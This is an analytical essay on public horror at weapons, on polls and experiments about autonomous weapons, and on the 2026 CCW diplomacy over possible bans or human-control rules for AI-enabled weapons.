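Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared six kinds of weapon in an online experiment with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Respondents read about a war in which Japan, an American ally, was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. The US military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people).

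Respondents approved least of nuclear weapons, which scored 0.91 points below conventional strikes on a five-point approval scale when other details were the same. Chemical and biological weapons scored about 0.75 points below conventional strikes, and cluster munitions 0.24 below. Cyber attacks scored 0.06 points above conventional strikes, a gap that could be due to chance.

Horror also made people care less about utility. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent added 0.27 points to approval of a conventional strike, but only about 0.09 to approval of a biological one. When made to choose, 76 per cent of respondents picked a non-nuclear strike with the lower chance of success over a nuclear strike with the higher one.

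Allison and colleagues conclude that the death toll mattered most, and respondents said so too. But raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points, and replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered it by more. Part of the aversion to nuclear weapons may come from the deaths people expect, because someone who reads that a nuclear strike would kill "many" people probably imagines more victims than someone who reads the same word about a conventional strike. The experiment therefore can't completely separate horror at a weapon from horror at the number of people it kills.

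Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the ranking. About 87 per cent of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike, and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical strike. However, the researchers did not ask respondents how bad they thought the counterattack would be.

Earlier experiments had found Americans much more willing to use nuclear weapons. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that respondents preferred a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda target when it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino found that a majority would back nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranian civilians if this saved 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues offered several alternatives to nuclear weapons instead of one, and their imaginary enemies could retaliate with nuclear weapons.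 Their respondents were also deciding about a factory rather than thousands of American lives. The experiments suggest that people feel horror at some weapons but will set it aside for a large enough benefit.

It is not even certain which weapons people find most horrible. A 2023 study led by Michal Smetana found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones.

More than two-thirds of Allison and colleagues' respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third felt that way about cluster munitions. More than a hundred countries have banned cluster munitions anyway, so a ban may not need intense public horror. (The United States is not one of those countries, and people in them may feel more strongly.)

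### What the polls show

Allison and colleagues did not test autonomous weapons, so nobody knows where these weapons would fall in the ranking. The best evidence comes from separate polls, whose results depend heavily on which question is asked.

The largest poll is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covers 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos, a polling company, asked how people felt about the use in war of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". On average, 61 per cent opposed it and 21 per cent supported it. Opposition was strongest in Sweden, at 76 per cent. India was the only country where a majority, 56 per cent, supported such weapons, but the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Ipsos (2019) reports that 56 per cent were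 opposed in a similar poll in January 2017.

In October 2019 another company, YouGov, asked people in ten European countries whether their own country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Human Rights Watch (2019) reports. About 73 per cent said yes. According to Swissinfo's *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots*, 13 per cent said no, and support was highest in Ireland, at 81 per cent.

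The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the YouGov poll and the Ipsos ones. The Ipsos question was reasonably neutral, but it left out what the weapons might achieve and whether an enemy had them.

More recent American polls show similar opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults in March 2026. It found that 57 per cent disagreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life in war, and 29 per cent agreed. The sponsor campaigns for limits on AI.

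The newest survey across several countries found more mixed views. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

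The table shows the average answers in five of the countries, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first column of figures shows how much people agreed with a principle, and the other two show how appropriate they found a particular use.

| Country | Machines should never decide life and death without human control | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself |
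|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |

People agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, but gave middling ratings to a weapon that makes such decisions. The wording probably explains some of the difference. The question described a defensive weapon that attacks only enemy forces, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more moral opposition. People also find it easier to agree with a principle than to judge a weapon. In Britain, 934 of the 1,000 respondents gave an opinion on the principle, but only 767 gave one on the defence system.

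AI decision-support systems seem to horrify people much less than autonomous weapons do. Spaniards rated the appropriateness of using AI to find enemy supply routes in satellite images at 5.30, and rated using it to identify targets for air strikes almost as high.

### How firm is the opposition?

A stigma protects a ban only if it persists when the weapon looks useful. Several experiments suggest that much of the opposition to autonomous weapons would weaken if the weapons looked useful.

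Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, argued that earlier polls had asked Americans about autonomous weapons without any context. Respondents became more willing for the United States to develop the weapons when he told them that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing for it to use them when this would protect American troops. Nine years later, a Gallup poll found that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 to 39 per cent, but that support rose when they were asked to suppose that another country was developing them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

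The political scientist Charli Carpenter accused Horowitz's study of bias in favour of the weapons. Horowitz replied in the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that ordinary polls have their own problem, because someone who dislikes all weapons will also object to autonomous ones. Jungherr and colleagues' survey helps to separate dislike of weapons in general from dislike of autonomy. British respondents rated AI that suggests attacks to soldiers during combat at 4.45 on a seven-point scale, and the system that attacks by itself at 3.89. Removing the human therefore lowered the rating by roughly half a point, although the two descriptions also differ in other ways.

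In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used a large American sample to test three possible reasons people oppose autonomous weapons: accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more error-prone than weapons under human control. There was limited evidence that concern for dignity mattered.

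The same researchers and a German colleague then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* they report that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

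Jungherr and colleagues cite research which found that some Americans oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction, while others would change their minds if the results were good enough. In the researchers' own data, moral opposition predicted lower ratings for the autonomous defence system. But belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor, so views of the weapon may change as people's experience of ordinary AI changes.

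Films may also influence people's views. In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter published a study of whether science fiction affects Americans' views of "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the keenest viewers, the link was stronger when the survey first reminded them of popular culture. This does not prove that the films caused the opposition, since viewers choose what to watch. If they did, fiction has helped make autonomous weapons horrifying, whereas campaigners against blinding lasers had to use photographs of gassed soldiers to evoke horror.

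Rosert and Sauer (2020) observe in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the term "killer robots" conveys a powerful threat but makes the weapons sound like science fiction. In 1986, many officials dismissed blinding lasers because they too sounded like science fiction.

### Dignity, blame and mistakes

When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons, 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill because this crosses a moral line, and 53 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Fewer people, 42 per cent, worried about technical failures, even though the risk of error mattered so much in the experiments. This may be because people do not always know which facts would change their minds.

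According to the dignity argument, killing is so serious that only someone who understands death should decide to do it. A soldier taking aim can recognise the target as a person, and can hesitate or refuse. A machine compares sensor readings with a pattern. On this view, it therefore treats the victim as an object, which is wrong even if a soldier could lawfully have shot the same person. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warning that such technology reduces people "to data points". Rosert and Sauer think this is the best argument against autonomous weapons, because better technology would not remove the objection.

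One reply to the dignity argument is that the victim's wounds are the same whoever chose the target. War also kills many people whom no soldier considered as individuals. An artillery crew fires at a map reference, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Its defenders can answer that the gunners at least chose the place and the moment, and that mines are objectionable partly because nobody makes that choice. But a commander who sends a drone to hunt trucks on one road for one hour has also chosen a place and a time, so the drone differs from artillery only in degree.

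The argument also fits the category of autonomous weapons poorly. It is strong against a drone that hunts people but weak against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. And it should apply to an officer who approves a name on a list after 20 seconds, as some Israeli officers said they did with Lavender, even though a human formally made that decision.

Another reply is that machines might spare civilians. They do not panic or take revenge, and they need not shoot first to protect themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answers that telling a civilian from a fighter often means judging someone's intentions from their voice, face or posture. A commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, which takes judgement as well as calculation. Software has become far better at interpreting speech and images since 2016, so we can no longer assume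 that machines will never manage this. But no army has published evidence that a weapon can do it reliably in battle.

Critics also suggest using the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as under the sea or in deserts. Human Rights Watch replies that supporters of cluster munitions once suggested the same limit, and armies then used those munitions in towns. This is a fair warning about how armies behave, but it applies to any weapon whose danger to civilians depends on where it is used.

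If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, anyone who still wanted a ban for the sake of dignity would have to accept more civilian deaths. Some people would accept that, but the experiments suggest that many others would not, since lower risk makes them more supportive of the weapons.

The problem of blame is partly legal. A machine cannot have the intention that most war crimes require, and punishing it would be pointless. Human Rights Watch argues that a commander would usually escape conviction too, unless he or she meant to commit a crime or had reason to foresee one and could have prevented it. Programmers could say they never foresaw the attack. Victims could rarely win compensation in court, because the law often protects governments and their weapons suppliers from such claims.

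Some critics reply that armies should not give up a weapon that reduces harm just so there is always a human to hold accountable. Others say that a person can be responsible for using a weapon without controlling each shot. A commander who knowingly launches an unreliable weapon into a town has made a choice courts could judge. Courts already find it hard to punish anyone for honest mistakes in war, so autonomy probably worsens an old problem rather than creating a new one.

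### Wounds, civilians and the social order

Autonomous weapons do not cause a distinctive wound. Rosert and Sauer contrast them with mines, which tear off limbs, and lasers, which blind. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a piloted one, so the injuries are the same. The bans on exploding bullets, expanding bullets and blinding lasers all depended on people's reaction to a particular injury, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have no such injury to show.

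Campaigners against autonomous weapons have much less evidence of harm to civilians than campaigners against mines had. Nobody has reliable figures for the victims of autonomous weapons. Manufacturers can also improve a drone's software to better distinguish soldiers from children, which an old mine cannot do. Rosert and Sauer warn that this could make an argument based on indiscriminate attacks obsolete.

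Autonomous weapons seem most horrible as a threat to the social order. People fear that machines might escape human control, or that governments will start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made with advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones assassinating politicians and students. A dictator with enough of these machines would no longer need soldiers willing to fire on their own people.

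These fears resemble the nobles' fear of the crossbow more than the disgust at gas or dum-dum bullets. They also concern what might happen if the weapons spread, which is harder to prove than a wound. This kind of horror has been a poor basis for a lasting ban.

### No shocking event so far

In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish that any of them killed anyone without human direction. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a clearer case, if the Ukrainian investigators are right about how it worked. Jungherr and colleagues also mention the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, for which the military reportedly used AI to select targets. Reports of civilian deaths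 there increased concern about AI decision-support systems.

None of these events has yet stirred public horror at autonomous weapons the way the gas attack at Ypres did at chlorine or the sinking of the *Lusitania* did at submarines. One reason is that people cannot see autonomy. Rosert and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. A photograph of the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have looked much the same if a pilot had steered the drone. Outraged people could also blame Russia for attacking a city, whatever they thought of the drone.

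A much larger massacre might overcome this, especially if the machines clearly attacked people their owners wanted to spare. But governments could respond by demanding more reliable weapons, as they did after accidents with other military technology. The experiments on error suggest that much of the public would be satisfied with that.

### Has public opinion ever decided a ban?

Human Rights Watch argues that public disgust has legal force under the Martens Clause. This provision in the law of war protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Critics reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law and cannot outlaw a weapon by itself. Even if Human Rights Watch is right, it is unclear what the public conscience dictates, because people's answers change when a rival is mentioned.

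Politicians pay some attention to public opinion, but they don't always follow it. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing opinion data changed the foreign policy views of British members of parliament, and in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. But the flood of American letters against submarine warfare in the 1920s did not persuade the US government to give up its submarines. In 2023 a majority of Republicans opposed sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and the Biden administration, which had more support among Democrats, sent them anyway.

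Rosert and Sauer note that the ban on blinding lasers hardly involved the public, since the Red Cross concentrated on persuading officials. The landmine ban is the best evidence for the power of public opinion. More than a thousand organisations joined the campaign, Princess Diana drew attention to it, and photographs showed individual victims. The campaign probably made the ban come sooner and cover more than governments would have chosen on their own. But it succeeded mainly with governments whose armies could manage without the mines.

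## Which AI-enabled weapons could be banned

In 2015 Human Rights Watch offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* with a list of twelve conditions for a successful ban, drawn from Watts's work and Crootof's own. Only one, engagement by campaigners and the public, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The other eleven were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that states would resist a ban. Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons had far more in common with crossbows and submarines than with blinding lasers.

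Human Rights Watch had accepted that lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might. It thought this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof objected that the same difference makes governments less willing to give them up. That seems right, since how much the world needs a ban is a separate question from how likely states are to accept one.

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found that some traits of these weapons made a ban more likely and others made it less likely. Watts thought it unlikely that states would soon accept a ban, or that enough of them would ratify even a specific rule, mainly because it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. A government that suspects a weapon may become important has a reason to wait. Uncertainty does not always work against a ban, however. The delegates of 1899 gave up gas shells partly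 because they expected little from them.

### The twelve criteria in 2026

The table compares Crootof's assessment with the position in 2026. The last column is a judgement, and several rows are open to dispute.

| A ban is likelier if... | Crootof, 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | No, it is uniquely effective for some tasks | No, and armies now have combat experience |
| other weapons can do the job | No | Partly, since a person can still choose most targets |
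| the weapon is familiar and well understood | No | Partly, since drones are familiar but their software can still surprise users |
| states have regulated something similar | No | Partly, through agreed principles that bind nobody |
| it is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies | No | No |
| armed forces have not yet adopted it | No | No, and they have many more |
| it causes unnecessary suffering | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
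| it is inherently indiscriminate | No | No, for most types |
| it provokes public concern and campaigning | Yes | Yes |
| enough states are committed | No | Partly, but not the main producers |
| the ban is clear and narrow | No | Partly, since states have agreed a description with unclear limits |
| others can detect violations | No | No |

As in 2015, one condition clearly favours a ban, but five that then counted against it are now mixed. Counting the conditions is crude because it gives them all the same weight. Effectiveness, substitutes, disruption and adoption by armed forces are also closely related, so a very useful weapon tends to fail all four. Armed forces already used antipersonnel mines widely in 1997, but most states banned them anyway.

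The change in substitutes probably matters most, because experience in Ukraine suggests that an army can keep most of the benefit of AI guidance while a person chooses the target. Governments could therefore ban some autonomous weapons while still using AI to guide their drones.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the CCW agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, but its scope is still unclear. The description covers weapons and technology that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without intervention by the person operating the system. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components with a functional link to the weapon, while the final text says only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find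 a target, a computer may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. A surveillance satellite could arguably become part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data to one. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

The experts also excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This would probably exclude most Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing their link. A drone that an operator sends to find any truck on a certain road does not seem to be excluded, because nobody has chosen a specific truck.

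### Banning a weapon or requiring human control

Rosert and Sauer think that campaigners made a ban harder to achieve by copying the campaigns against lasers and mines. Those campaigns targeted recognisable categories of weapon. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree can vary between tasks and from one moment to the next. This makes it hard for a campaign to separate the autonomous weapons it wants to stigmatise from acceptable ones.

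They recommend that governments write a duty of meaningful human control into the law of war instead of banning a category of weapons. The duty would apply whatever the weapon looked like, so lawyers would not need to decide whether a particular drone was a "killer robot". It would also fit the dignity argument, which concerns who decides to kill.

A duty of meaningful human control would be a rule about how armies use their weapons, and such rules have a worse record than complete bans. Submarine commanders in 1939, who were generally required to ensure a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking it, could at least tell whether they had complied. "Meaningful" control is much vaguer. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may claim to have controlled the attack, and a government that wants fast attacks will be inclined to agree. The duty might work better if states also agreed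 on minimum checks, but those would be harder to negotiate.

### Candidates for a narrower ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Armies give up less under a narrower ban. The protocol on blinding lasers succeeded in this way, by still allowing laser rangefinders and laser-guided weapons.

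The table shows ratings of military utility and perceived horror for these weapons and four other uses of military AI. No poll has compared all six, so the horror ratings are estimates.

| Weapon or use | Military utility | Perceived horror | Substitute | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select people as targets | Modest so far | High | Drones with a person choosing the target | Sometimes, from wreckage |
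| Swarms of small anti-personnel drones | Unproven, possibly high | High | Piloted drones, artillery | They would see the attack, but not always the autonomy |
| Systems with unpredictable effects | Low | High | More predictable systems | Rarely |
| AI that decides on nuclear launches | Low for most nuclear powers | Very high | Human decision and forces that survive a first strike | Almost never |
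| Decision-support systems | High | Low to moderate | Larger, slower staffs | Almost never |
| Missile defences | Can save a ship or base | Low | None against the fastest attacks | Often, but hardly anyone wants to ban them |

A ban on machines that select people as targets would let armies keep most of what autonomy has achieved so far. The AI-guided drones that have had the clearest effect in Ukraine attack trucks, and armies could still use piloted drones to attack soldiers. The ban would resemble the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not prohibit mines made for vehicles.

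It would also share that treaty's awkward exceptions. A drone that destroys a truck usually kills the driver. The Russian drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have been looking for propane tanks, so a rule against targeting people might not have covered it. (Deliberately attacking civilians is already illegal whatever weapon an army uses.)

These weapons could also become more useful. If drones make roads too dangerous for vehicles, more soldiers will move on foot, and armies will want drones that can find them despite jamming. A country with a long hostile border might want guns or drones that attack anyone who crosses it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty for much the same reason. But an autonomous drone can return to base or switch itself off when the fighting ends.

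Investigators could sometimes prove a breach of a ban. A drone with a camera and no antenna must have finished its attack without an operator, and software from its computer might show that engineers had trained it to recognise people. But a drone with an antenna can also attack without an operator, explosions destroy evidence, and an army can change the software after an inspection.

**Swarms of small anti-personnel drones**, the weapons in the film *Slaughterbots*, make people fear for both civilians and the political order. An army could use them to clear trenches or buildings without risking soldiers. Their battlefield value is still mostly a forecast, but the same was true of bombers in the 1920s, and that forecast made governments reluctant to give bombers up.

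Requiring a person to approve each target would slow a swarm without making it useless. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a target during the same ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds. About 50 people could approve all the attacks, while piloting the drones individually might take 1,000 people. This would work only if the drones kept their links to their operators, which an enemy would try hard to break.

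Governments could instead ban drones below a certain weight, much as they renounced exploding projectiles under 400 grams in 1868. Anyone can weigh a captured drone, so violations would be much easier to prove. But the ban would also cover the small piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on, and neither would accept that. Limiting the ban to autonomous drones would again require inspecting software.

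**Systems with unpredictable effects.** A ban on unpredictable systems should be among the easiest to accept, because commanders dislike weapons that may hit their own troops. Uncertainty about effects was one of the main reasons American officials gave up biological weapons in 1969. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross reported that a ban on unpredictable systems had wide support among the government experts, but it did not reach their final text. Earlier in the year, participants in an informal meeting had complained that a draft omitted agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

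Part of the problem with banning unpredictable weapons may be that nobody has defined how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned. All machine-learning software makes some mistakes its designers did not expect, and no government will describe its own weapon as unpredictable. The law already forbids weapons whose effects an army cannot limit as the law requires. A new ban would add most if it required states to test weapons in realistic conditions and use them only in those conditions. Outsiders would still struggle to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one that had malfunctioned.

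**AI in nuclear launch decisions.** Most nuclear powers would gain very little from allowing software to launch nuclear weapons without human approval. The main advantage would be speed, but a country with missile submarines does not need to respond within minutes. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might see more value in it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed its leaders, although most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to act.

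The danger of letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is easy to understand. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over such decisions. American and Chinese officials have since discussed human control of military AI more broadly, but their governments have published no joint commitment to it.

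Of the six, AI control of nuclear launch most resembles the weapons that states have given up. Rivals could not inspect a state's launch software, but each government has a reason to comply even if others cheat, because keeping people in control protects it from its own software's mistakes. The ban would be limited, since AI could still analyse the warning on which a leader has only minutes to act. Because few governments want to let AI launch nuclear weapons, the ban is also a weak test of whether horror can restrain a state.

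A ban on decision-support systems, the AI software that proposes targets, is very unlikely. Armies already rely on this software, the public finds it less disturbing than weapons that attack by themselves, and an outsider cannot tell from a bomb crater how the attacker chose the target. It is also hard to separate this software from ordinary computing, since military staffs have used databases to plan attacks for decades.

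Rules on how people use the software are more realistic. An army could require a minimum review, record what the officer saw and limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Courts or military investigators could check the records afterwards, though an enemy could not. If Sari's broad reading of the September description is right, a program that supplies information to an autonomous weapon might count as part of that weapon. Governments would probably resist that reading because it would extend the rules to much of their intelligence equipment.

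Ships need automatic defences against fast missiles. These systems aim mainly at objects and seldom horrify anyone, so any ban that armed forces might accept will have to exclude them. The phrase about loss of life in the experts' description may help exclude them, but the same guns can shoot down an aircraft with people inside, so most navies would want a clearer exception.

### Where governments stand

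On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution asking the CCW's members to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly's resolution from the previous year was milder, asking members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

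The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. In early 2020, Rosert and Sauer had counted only 30 members supporting the campaign's call.

Governments disagreed over both timing and legal force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

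The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The historical record gives some support to the American point about legal form, since Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status made little difference to whether states kept it. But an informal agreement still needs to forbid something new, because one that only restates existing law would leave armies free to do what they already consider lawful.

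Russia objected even to the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia had also blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. In the early hours of 21 November, the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

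Under the mandate, the experts are to prepare a document that sets out how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development, but the mandate does not commit members to ban any weapon. The experts must recommend what legal form the document should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol, and report in 2028. They will meet for ten days a year and must agree by consensus, so one government can block the recommendation.

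The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which asked the experts only for elements of an instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a text to write, but the disagreement that prevented a binding mandate in November will remain when they recommend its legal form.

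The September elements contain what the experts could agree on. States should keep the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop it where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against people trusting machines too readily, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. More than 70 states accept the elements as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But most of the elements describe good military practice, and they rule out very few weapons.

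### Do the opponents have the most to gain?

Three of the five opponents fit the claim about military utility fairly well. The United States and Russia are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and Israel makes the Harpy. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result in Geneva to opposition from such large arms producers. Belarus and North Korea fit less well and may have voted mainly as Russia's allies.

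The pattern is weaker among the other states. Ukraine, which has used AI-guided drones on a larger scale than almost any other country, did not vote against the resolution. Many of the 163 supporters are probably buying attack drones too. Voting for negotiations commits a government to little, especially if it expects Russia or the United States to block the talks, so the vote does not prove that the government would give anything up.

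Votes also change faster than military needs. In 2023 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and India opposed it. In 2026 the United States opposed a resolution on the subject and India did not. The American vote may have changed partly because the 2026 text was more demanding, and probably also because a new administration was less interested in arms control.

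The United States might benefit more from a ban than from having none, because it owns many expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles that cheap autonomous drones could help a weaker enemy destroy. Britain supported limits on aircraft and submarines when it feared that these weapons would weaken its naval power. The Pentagon could reason similarly, but it would have to believe that China and Russia would obey a ban whose violations are hard to detect. If it doubted that, it could still consider the weapons too dangerous to give up, even if they helped its enemies more.

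China's position is easier to reconcile with self-interest. Since 2018 it has signalled support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It has also defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, they must be impossible to switch off and must learn by themselves in ways people do not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so this ban would not affect most Chinese programmes.

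Japan shows why a state may resist binding rules even if it does not want the weapons. In 2024 it said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. But it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours or its main ally.

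### A treaty without the main producers

Some campaigners have given up on consensus. The Future of Life Institute says in the headline of *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere", as governments did with mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2020 and suggested that the CCW's members vote by majority instead, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. Majority voting now looks difficult, because the members could not even adopt rules of procedure in November.

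Another objection was that too few governments supported binding rules and that none was leading the effort as Canada had led the mine ban. Research on how norms spread suggests that support from about a third of all states, including influential ones, can be enough to persuade others. About half of the world's states now support binding rules, while only 25 had backed a declaration on cluster munitions shortly before Norway took those talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The number of supporters is therefore no longer the main obstacle. A government with a large modern army that was willing to accept limits on its own weapons would help more than another 20 supporting states.

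A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably be stronger than anything the CCW can produce by 2028, but at first it would bind mostly states that do not make autonomous weapons. It could still affect the states that make them. A NATO member that joined would have to decide whether its soldiers could fight beside American drones that selected people as targets, or whether it needed an exception like the one in the cluster munitions convention.
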